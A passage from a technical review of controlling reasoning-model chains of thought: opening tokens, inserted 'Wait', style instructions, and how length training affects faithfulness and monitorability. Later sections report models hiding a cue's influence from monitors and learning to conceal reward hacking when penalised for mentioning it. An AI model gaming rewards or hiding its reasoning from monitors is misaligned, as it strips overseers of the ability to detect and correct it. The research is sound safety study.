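| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 81.7% (3,253) | 58.6% (337) |

The short openings cut the reasoning by nearly 90% in every row. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 3 points on school maths, which may be a good trade, but all three models lost more than 11 points on competition problems.

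### Replacing one token

The first word might matter only because of the text that follows it. For example, "Okay" could lead the model to restate the problem at length, which could in turn lead to long reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only the first token to "To" or "First", and let the model continue. For comparison, they also let it continue from the unaltered openings.

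These are the results on GSM8K, with the average number of remaining tokens in brackets:

| Model | Original opening | "To" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 88.6% (1,461) | 86.3% (419) | 86.9% (525) |
| Qwen 7B | 94.8% (1,019) | 93.7% (483) | 94.5% (347) |
| Llama 8B | 89.0% (1,348) | 86.6% (683) | 85.9% (666) |

A single token 200 positions earlier cut the remaining reasoning by half to three quarters, so the text in between can't be the whole explanation.

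In one example, a shop owner makes 50 cents on each goldfish and is 45% short of the $100 needed for a new tank. The model has to work out how many fish the owner sold. After "Okay" and the 199 tokens that followed it, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote another 659 tokens, finding the answer of 110 and rechecking it several times. When "First" replaced "Okay" before the same 199 tokens, the model wrote 224 tokens, calculated 110 and stopped.

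Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay", an opening associated with longer reasoning, lengthened the remaining reasoning. On MATH-500, the Llama model's remaining reasoning grew from 278 tokens to 1,991, and its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 66.8%. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's grew only from 43 tokens to 75. The comparison excluded most short GSM8K traces because they end before 200 tokens, and the ones it included were nearly finished.

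Replacing the opening late reduces accuracy much less than starting with a short opening. On MATH-500, the smallest model lost 2.1 points when "To" replaced the original opening after 200 tokens, compared with 11.5 points when it began with a short opening. Late replacement also saved fewer tokens, since the remaining reasoning shrank by only 41%. The 199 tokens written after "Okay" probably contain some useful work, such as a careful reading of the problem.

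The effect also varies by task. The replacement shortened the remaining reasoning by 15% to 42% on FOLIO, a logic test, but by only 5% to 13% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

### Where the first token has its effect

To find out where the first token still matters later in the trace, Liu and colleagues computed the model's next-token probabilities twice at every position, changing only the first token. Let $p_t$ be the probabilities at position $t$ when the trace begins with "First", $q_t$ the probabilities when it begins with "Okay", and $m_t$ the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how different they are:

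$$J_t=\frac12\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{m_t(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{m_t(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and log 2 (about 0.69) if the two versions have no possible next token in common. For example, after the model calculates 110 goldfish, a trace that began with "Okay" might continue with "Wait" 60% of the time and "Therefore" 40% of the time. If the figures for a trace that began with "First" are 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.15.

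Divergence was near zero at most positions, and the top 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These high-divergence positions were more common early in the trace but also occurred much later, and the model tended to attend more to the first token at these positions. Many of them may be places where the model either rechecks or moves on, as in the example, though that is only a guess.

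Next, they blocked attention to the first token in every layer wherever the divergence passed a threshold. On the two maths sets, this closed 51% to 96% of the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces. Blocking attention at every third position closed less of the gap, although it affected far more positions. Much of the first token's effect on length therefore seems to come through the sensitive positions. But the gap closed partly because the "First" traces became longer, so this isn't a way to shorten reasoning.

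The results on HumanEval were less consistent. For two of the three models, blocking every third position worked better than blocking only the sensitive ones. The opening has less effect on length in programming problems, so there was a smaller gap to close.

In another test, the researchers sampled the next token at sensitive positions from the model's probabilities given the other opening, without changing attention. Traces that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and traces that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter, even though the first token stayed the same.

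### A setting between reasoning and no reasoning

The model has presumably learned to reason at length after "Okay" from training examples in which the word comes before a long trace, since the word's meaning doesn't call for long reasoning. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this and uses the connection to create a middle setting for models that can switch reasoning on or off.

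They started Qwen3-8B's replies in five ways and measured accuracy in percent, using the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024:

| Start of the reply | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pair of think tags (reasoning off) | 83.2 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| Opening think tag, then "Okay" (reasoning on) | 94.6 | 71.6 | 60.9 |
| "Okay" with no think tag | 94.1 | 72.7 | 59.3 |
| An invented "reason" tag, then "Okay" | 94.0 | 72.7 | 56.6 |
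| Empty pair of think tags, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 |

With "Okay" at the start, the model did about as well without the think tag as with it. This fits Raschka's view that the tags themselves add little. The last row combines a signal to skip reasoning with a signal to start it, and the result falls between the two.

Mid-Think uses this combination and adds an invented tag before "Okay" to mark where the reasoning begins. The method requires no training. The table shows accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

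| Model and test | Reasoning off | Mid-Think | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 86.3% (899) | 92.1% (2,589) | 94.4% (4,904) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 68.2% (718) | 74.6% (1,655) | 86.8% (3,957) |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8% (760) | 49.7% (2,212) | 65.9% (9,931) |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8% (509) | 62.7% (2,147) | 72.3% (8,959) |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B kept most of the benefit of reasoning with about half the tokens. A limit of 5,000 reasoning tokens gave the same accuracy (92.2%) but used 4,136 tokens on average, and a limit of 2,000 gave 89.6% with 2,673. The middle setting worked much less well for programming, where Qwen3-8B scored 16 points lower than with full reasoning.

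The opening word has to match the model's training, so a developer has to check how the model's traces usually begin before using this method. When Yang and colleagues used "We" instead of "Okay" on Qwen3-8B, the model scored 82.2% on MATH-500 with 1,104 tokens, almost the same as with reasoning off. But "We" worked on DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces normally begin with "We need". That model scored 88.8%, between 82.4% with reasoning off and 90.8% with reasoning on. The method also offers only one intermediate setting, so it can't replace a token limit when the budget has to be exact.

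### Words that start a check

Words later in the trace also affect what the model does next. Ling and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 sort the steps in a small model's traces by purpose. Steps that began with "Wait" consistently reflected on earlier work, while steps that began with "Then" mostly stated something new. This alone doesn't show that "Wait" causes the model to reflect, since the model may write the word because it is already about to reflect.

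*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers better evidence because it inserts "Wait" itself instead of leaving the model to write it. Models had to continue from their own reasoning, which contained an error. Appending "Wait" raised average accuracy to 79.6% on a set based on GSM8K, more than four times the rate without it, and to 50.4% on a harder set, about two and a half times the rate without it. These tests favour checking because there is always an error to find, whereas ordinary reasoning that a program prolongs with "Wait" may contain none.

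Models already write such words often. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 per response, 37% of them "wait", and argued that they can trap a model in repeated self-reflection. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found "wait" and "alternatively" more often in incorrect traces, but interpreted this as models trying to repair mistakes. Hard problems could also cause both more mistakes and more checking, so the association doesn't show that the words do harm.

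Forbidding the words is a more direct test. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, doing this shortened responses by 17% for R1-Qwen-1.5B, with no change in average accuracy. For R1-Qwen-7B, responses became 14% shorter and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. A limit of 4,096 tokens probably helped, since shorter reasoning is more likely to finish within it. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ban on a model that also reads images. Its responses became about 18% shorter, and accuracy on MMMU, a test with college-level questions about images, fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. Many of the checks, but not all, seem unnecessary.

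### Asking for a style

Models often ignore requests about the style of their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models on 300 questions, each with an instruction about language, length or format. The models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer, but only 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning.

None of the models wrote its reasoning entirely in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. They did better when asked to reason in a particular language, and DeepSeek-R1 complied every time. This task was slightly easier than it sounds because English was one of the seven languages, so a model that always reasons in English would comply about one time in seven.

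Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, looked for the cause in the first words of the chain of thought. Their instructions asked for Spanish, capitals, numbered sentences, leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits, such as "e" with 3), or a marker word such as "BEEP" at the beginning or end of each sentence. They scored compliance from 0 to 1, for example by the share of letters that were capitals.

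Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 0.06 or lower on all six instructions. Without any instruction, "Okay" had 99.89% of the probability at the start of Qwen's reasoning and 99.52% at the start of OLMo's. With an instruction, it still had 99.40% and 98.48%. At the Qwen team's recommended top-p of 0.95, sampling would always pick "Okay", because its probability alone exceeds the cutoff.

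The instructions made suitable first tokens more likely, but the total probability of those tokens stayed below 0.25%. The models therefore began with "Okay" and mostly continued in their usual style.

This problem is worse in some models than in others. In a comparison of 12 models, average compliance with the Spanish instruction ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3-32B to 0.96 for Qwen3.6-27B. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.82 on the capitals instruction.

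### Changing the opening

Van Deventer and colleagues then supplied the beginning of a trace in the requested style and let the model write the rest. The table shows compliance when they gave the instruction alone and when they also supplied 1 or 64 tokens. The scores exclude the supplied text.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B: alone | 1 token | 64 tokens | GLM-5.2: alone | 1 token | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
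| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Capitals | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Leetspeak | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Numbered sentences | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Marker before each sentence | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Marker after each sentence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

One opening token was enough to make Qwen3-32B write mostly in Spanish or number most of its sentences, so the model could reason in these styles but rarely started to. Getting it to end each sentence with a marker took a longer example, which makes sense because one opening token can't show how a sentence should end.

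GLM-5.2 often followed the instructions without a supplied opening, and adding one sometimes made it follow them less well. One supplied token lowered its score for numbered sentences from 0.77 to 0.05. A forced opening is therefore most useful for a model with a very fixed habit, and developers should test it before using it on other models.

Another method is to forbid "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token, so the model has to choose a different one. This raised average compliance across the six instructions from 0.03 to 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and to 0.27 for OLMo. When the prompt also contained a worked example in the requested style, both models reached 0.45.

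These averages include some failures. Qwen3-32B never numbered its sentences, even with both the ban and the example. Adding the ban to the example also lowered its score for markers after sentences from 0.69 to 0.38. OLMo did better at Spanish with the ban alone (0.78) than with both (0.44).

### Style control and monitorability

If a model can change how its reasoning looks, it might also be able to make it less informative. Van Deventer and colleagues compared the 12 models' compliance and monitorability. In each of six tests, they used another model to check for something about the first model's behaviour from its reasoning, without the final answer. They used rank correlations, which are +1 if the models come in the same order on both measures and −1 if the order is reversed.

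The clearest positive results came from a physics test, where the reader had to identify the theorems that the model used. Compliance with the six style and formatting instructions correlated with monitorability at 0.29 to 0.74. In a test with hints to the answer, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. Two other tests showed mostly weak correlations, one was mixed, and one on moral judgements was positive throughout. With instructions to withhold information, a new opening brought less consistent gains, and some correlations with monitorability were negative.

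These correlations don't show that teaching a model to number its sentences would make it easier to monitor, since differences in training could affect both measures. With only 12 models, a few changes in rank can also alter the result considerably. On the physics test, all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.96, and the uncertainty of each score was often as large as the gaps between models.

### What a forced style costs in accuracy

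Language is the only aspect of style with much evidence on accuracy. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, put a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French" after the opening think tag, translated into the language they wanted. This is the same technique as Wu and colleagues' first-person insertions. They tested it in 11 languages. The table compares an instruction in the prompt with the same instruction plus the inserted sentence, in percent:

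| Model and test | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, AIME | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, school maths | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, AIME | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, school maths | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

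The sentence made the models use the requested language almost every time, but on AIME they lost a third or more of their correct answers. On school maths they lost few or none. R1-Qwen-32B already used the requested language on most of the school problems, so the sentence had little to change.

*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept the questions in English and changed only the language of the reasoning, again with an inserted opening. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems of medium difficulty fell from 53.6% in English to 45.9% in languages with plenty of training text, and to 13.2% in those with little. This suggests that the language of the question isn't the main cause of the loss.

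Some of these losses might come from the opening rather than the language, since the inserted sentence replaces "Okay". In *Beyond Input Understanding*, the Swahili version even ends with the word for "First". But Qi and colleagues also used an English version of their sentence, and models that reasoned in English still did better than those that reasoned in other languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found evidence that the language itself matters. A model given Swahili or Telugu traces translated into English usually answered more accurately than with the original traces.

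Forcing a model to reason in the user's language can lower its performance, but training can reduce the loss. In *MET* (2026), forcing Qwen3-4B to do this lowered its average score on a moral-reasoning task by 2.17 points. After training, the model used the user's language about 90% of the time without being forced, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model did without forcing. A little training may not be enough for harder tasks. After Qi and colleagues trained R1-Qwen-7B on 100 or 250 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, it used the right language more often but still lost accuracy.

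There is much less evidence on terse formats. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) tested Chain-of-Draft, a method that asks for very short notes, on five commercial models and concluded that forced brevity often harms reasoning on complex tasks. Lin and colleagues' large losses with "To" are consistent with this. But in both cases the model may also have taken fewer reasoning steps, so the losses can't be attributed to style. A fair test would keep the steps the same and change only the wording, as in the terse and chatty versions of the popcorn problem. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) defines formats that would suit such a test, including one with only nouns and main verbs and another with no verbs.

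Van Deventer and colleagues scored compliance without regard to whether the answer was right, so the effect of capitals, numbered sentences and marker words on accuracy is unknown. Their interventions also remove "Okay" from the start of the trace, a change that shortened reasoning and lowered accuracy in other models. A developer who changes the opening to get a different format should measure length and accuracy as well as compliance.

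## What control does to the faithfulness of the reasoning

A chain of thought can be short, in the requested format and followed by a correct answer, and still mislead the reader about why the model gave that answer. Accuracy and token counts don't measure this, so researchers test faithfulness separately. Most results so far concern models trained to reason briefly. There is much less evidence on inserted tokens, and Tong and colleagues report no faithfulness test for StreamingThinker.

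### Predicting the model's other answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure faithfulness with *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG. A second model, the predictor, reads a question and the first model's answer to it. It then guesses how the first model will answer a related question, once without the chain of thought from the original question and once with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares of correct guesses, then

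$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

The score is 0 if the trace doesn't help the predictor and 1 if it removes every error.

The questions come from seven datasets. In six, the model predicts an outcome for a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. In the seventh, it chooses whom a self-driving car should spare. The related questions are similar real cases from the same dataset. Three models of 20 to 32 billion parameters act as predictors.

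For the open model Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.18% of the time without the trace and 77.92% with it:

$$\frac{0.7792-0.6418}{1-0.6418}=\frac{0.1374}{0.3582}\approx 38.4\%$$

Even a perfect explanation would not bring NSG to 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model says yes in 60% of runs, nobody can correctly predict a single run more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sample ten answers to each question and calculate the NSG of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common answer. For the three models they started from, this ceiling was between 64% and 73%.

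### Detecting an influence on the answer

One test of monitorability adds a cue that may sway the model, such as a statement that most of the user's colleagues believe a certain wrong option is correct. Another model, the monitor, reads only the chain of thought and judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

Scoring the monitor is awkward because nobody knows which individual answers the cue caused. Suppose the model picks the wrong option in 20% of runs without the cue and 60% with it. At least two thirds of those answers in the cued runs are then due to the cue. In general, if the shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the fraction is

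$$f=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Let $m$ be the share of these answers that the monitor flags. Let $n_0$ be the share of responses without the cue that it correctly leaves alone, and $n_1$ the same share for cued responses in which the model chose another option. The score, called g-mean², is

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{f}\right)\sqrt{n_0\,n_1}$$

In the example, a monitor with $m=0.5$ and $n_0=n_1=0.9$ would score 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The measure is lenient in one way, because flagging the wrong two thirds of the answers would score the same as flagging the right ones.

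Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another in this way, especially when the monitored model works as an agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Taking the reasoning away

Researchers can also remove or alter some of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace *necessary* if the answer changes. They also want the trace $C$ to be *sufficient*, meaning that a reader could work out the answer $A$ from it (low entropy $H(A\mid C)$), and *complete*, meaning that the prompt $P$ adds no information about the answer once the trace is known ($I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$). If a hint in the prompt changes the answer while the trace stays the same, the trace is incomplete.

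One way to measure necessity is to block the answer's attention to the trace and compute how far the answer's probabilities move:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\bigr)$$

One measure of faithfulness is how much a model's answers change when its reasoning trace is blocked. It is zero if the model would answer identically without the trace. Jia and colleagues checked the measure on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models that judged the traces, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and R1-Qwen-14B 54.3%. But blocking the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, so Qwen3-8B scored as less faithful even though it acknowledged the hint more often.

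That may be because a model that takes its answer from a hint doesn't need a reasoning trace to do so, even if it would mention the hint when it writes one. Jia and colleagues prefer a gradient-based measure, which estimates how much a tiny change to each token's internal vector would affect the answer. This measure ranked the two models correctly, but a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

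In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a simpler procedure. They cut each trace after every sentence, insert the end-of-thinking token and the start of an answer, and record the model's answer. On Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model generated 760 tokens on average after the last change. Simple rules for stopping once the answer had settled could save about 500 tokens per query, with a 2% drop in accuracy.

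Their title slightly overstates the evidence. The 32% is an average over four kinds of task, including choosing a tool from a list, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half the traces contained a change. Their formula counts every token in a trace whose answer never changes as written "after" the last change. It is also hard to see how most answers in school maths could be settled early, since StreamingThinker's accuracy there doubled between D1 and D2.

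The early answers are also less firm than the word "decide" suggests. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, each trace had about three brief flips, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues smooth these out by ignoring a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences, which is a sensible way to choose a stopping point. But a forced answer only shows what the model would say if interrupted, and the reasoning that followed could have changed it.

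A trace can be informative even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. A model might settle on "no diabetes" at once because the patient's glucose is normal, and then write that reason down. Deleting the sentence would not change the answer, but reading it would help someone predict the answer for the next patient. Such a trace would score well on NSG but be counted as useless in a deletion test.

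### Training models to reason briefly

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how control affects faithfulness. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three ways to reward shorter reasoning.

L1 puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it. ThinkPrune cuts every response at a fixed limit and rewards the model if the remaining text has the right answer, so a response that is already short gets no pressure to shrink. The third method, a group length penalty or GLP, compares several responses to the same problem. If the shortest has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$, the length term for response $y_i$ is

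$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{|y_i|-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

Before weighting, GLP adds up to 0.5 to a correct response's reward for being the shortest and subtracts up to 0.5 for being the longest. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but gains none for being short. Because the term depends on relative length, GLP keeps favoring shorter responses however short they get.

Each L1 model ran with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 settings. The table gives NSG in percent, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is the share of the ten sampled answers that match the model's most common one.

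| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7 (89.1) | 29.8 (90.9) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0 (87.9) | 29.6 (91.3) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| GLP | 23.0 (84.9) | 33.1 (90.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6 (88.0) | 30.6 (89.4) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3 (87.1) | 26.4 (89.3) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4 (86.2) | 25.3 (87.8) | 20.3 (83.2) |

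NSG was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 accounts for eight of those, partly because each L1 model counts as three settings. ThinkPrune and GLP together lowered it significantly in three of their six settings.

L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by around 70% and cut its NSG from 38.4% to about 21%. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by almost as much, 65%, but the model's NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, which suggests that a much shorter trace can still contain the information a predictor needs.

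Each comparison is with the model before this training, so the extra maths training may have caused some of the changes. ThinkPrune's results on Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B suggest this effect is small, since those models were given the same kind of training on the same problems and showed no loss.

### Why consistency matters more than length

Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in length. In the L1 rows, too, every model was least consistent at the largest target, and two of the three had their lowest NSG there, although they wrote more. Longer reasoning may give two runs more chances to diverge. Ghosal and colleagues also found that answers varied more as they added "Wait".

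When a model becomes less consistent, the ceiling on its NSG falls, however good its explanations are. Olmo3-7B's ceiling fell from 73.0% to 47.1% with L1 at 3,000 tokens. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate how much of each loss in NSG the lower ceiling explains, assuming that the model still achieves the same fraction of its ceiling. The lower ceiling explains about three quarters of the loss for Olmo3-7B with L1, and more than half in eight of the 11 settings that got worse. It explains only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1's two smaller targets, so the traces themselves probably became less useful in those settings.

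The diabetes dataset has the clearest example. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training at 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of runs for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. The traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and NSG from 76.7% to 11.8%.

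The drop in NSG is perhaps only partly a loss of faithfulness in the everyday sense. Each trace might accurately describe its own run even though the runs disagree with one another, and NSG can't distinguish this from a trace that misreports its run. The distinction matters a lot to someone investigating one past decision, for whom the drop in NSG may overstate the problem, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the model will do with the next patient.

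Training improved scores on some datasets. On a bank marketing dataset, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's NSG by around 20 points, and consistency rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%.

The traces were least helpful on pairs of cases that get different answers, where a reader would most want help. In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. Before any length training, Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. In its trace for the first patient, the model considered genetic risk but set it aside and concluded that glucose was the main determinant. All three predictors that read this trace guessed no for the second patient, while all three that had not read it guessed yes. On such pairs, the original models' traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Length training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in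 10 of the 15 settings.

### Influences mostly stay visible

Monitorability held up better. One set of tests added information about the user's views, either as a summary or as raw data such as emails or browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on g-mean², even with up to 70% less reasoning. The shortest traces still opened with the user's profile, in phrases like "Since Greg is left leaning", which are brief enough that they can survive a lot of shortening.

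The other set used 150 medical questions with a cue for a wrong option, attributed either to colleagues or to what doctors most often diagnose. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but L1 at 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

These losses tracked how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length, with a correlation of 0.68. Absolute length doesn't explain them, because Olmo3-7B with that target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune but scored lower (0.49 against 0.83). A developer therefore can't pick one safe minimum number of tokens for every model.

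The reasoning stopped showing the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often no longer mentioned the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. They are harder to detect because a monitor can find the cue and still conclude that the clinical argument determined the answer.

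Some models also became easier to sway. The cue about the most frequent diagnosis raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the cued answer by 25 percentage points without training and by 39 after GLP. A monitorability score doesn't capture this change because it only measures whether the influence shows.

Earlier evidence on length penalties is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Another study they cite found that length penalties reduced monitorability in toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left agents working on long tasks out of their own experiments because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the available tests reliably enough.

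### Other behaviour that changes with length

Shortening the reasoning can also change how a model behaves in ways that neither accuracy nor NSG would show. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their originals on safety, on questions that the supplied text can't answer, and on questions in 29 languages. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

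| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Accuracy across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1, exact target | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| "Be concise." in the prompt | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues' own training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

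L1 lowered the model's safety score on harmful requests by ten points while improving two of the other scores. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, mainly lowered the multilingual score. On a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, L1 hardly changed safety but reduced the share of unanswerable questions recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. The damage depends on the method and the model, so a developer can't infer it from the number of tokens saved.

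The "Be concise." row is the closest example here to control without training, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. With that prompt, safe responses fell by 5.8 points, or 23 of the 400 requests. The same prompt had no such effect on the smaller models that Zeng and colleagues tried, and each figure comes from a single run, so the result is a reason to test for the problem but not to expect it.

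Their own method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with safety taken into account. It shortened reasoning by 19.3% on ordinary reasoning tests and had the most even results. Part of its advantage on safety may come from shortening less. Zeng and colleagues rate each method with

$$E=\left(\frac{\text{score}}{\text{original score}}\right)^{2}\sqrt{\frac{\text{original length}}{\text{length}}}$$

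On harmful requests, $E$ is 0.81 for L1 and 0.92 for the paper's method. The scores in the table imply that L1 shortened the reasoning on these requests by nearly a fifth, and the paper's method by about 6%.

All of these tests measure the model's answers or actions, not whether its reasoning describes how it reached them. This includes FaithEval, which, despite its name, tests the model on unanswerable questions.

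### A penalty on what the model writes

The methods so far reward a short trace, whatever it contains. Penalising the content seems more dangerous. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who directly penalised a model for writing about *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The model learned to hide its intent and kept hacking.

Google reported a similar effect after analysing an existing training run to estimate the effects of training on the chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start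 to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% roughly reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

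This applies to training more than to inserting tokens into a finished model. Adding "Wait" doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't train the model to conceal anything. The risk would arise if a developer used rewards to teach a style, for example by penalising hesitant words or remarks about the grader, because a monitor may rely on them.

Jia and colleagues try to avoid the problem without changing the reward. One of their methods prevents the answer from attending to the prompt during the training update, which encourages the model to get its answer through the reasoning. They test this partly on faulty code, where a model can pass the visible tests with a hard-coded table of answers while its trace describes real debugging. Their methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning.

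### Rewritten notes, inserted phrases and forced stops

We can only infer how far any of this applies to StreamingThinker. One could reasonably argue either that its traces are misleading or that they really guide the answer.

The notes may mislead readers, partly because of how the training examples were made. Two larger models wrote and tidied the notes in those examples while they could see the whole problem. A small model trained on the examples learns to produce similar notes, but it may not use them as a reader would assume. Its final answer can still draw directly on the input, which stays in the source cache. The filters on the training data don't test for this.

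The mitochondria example, where the D1 answer contradicts the last note, looks like a case of this. Someone predicting the answer from the notes would have said yes, but the model gave a different answer, so the trace isn't sufficient in Jia and colleagues' terms.

The missing steps at D1 are a different problem. In the popcorn question, the two unwritten subtractions are easy to reconstruct, so omitting them does little harm. In the question about Dickinson's schools, the model apparently relied on general knowledge that it never wrote down. A completeness test would miss this too, because it only detects information that went from the prompt to the answer without passing through the trace.

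The program inserts "Wait, let me check again" into every D3 trace, however certain the model was. A monitor that treats such phrases as evidence of uncertainty would misread every inserted one. The model can't be relied on to point out the insertion either, since DeepSeek-R1 described an order planted in its reasoning as its own decision. The program has a record of what it inserted, so the simplest remedy is to mark those words before anyone reads the trace.

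After a forced stop, a model may continue reasoning in its answer. A monitor that reads only the text between the think tags, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' did, would miss this reasoning, so monitors for systems that use forced stops should also read the answer.

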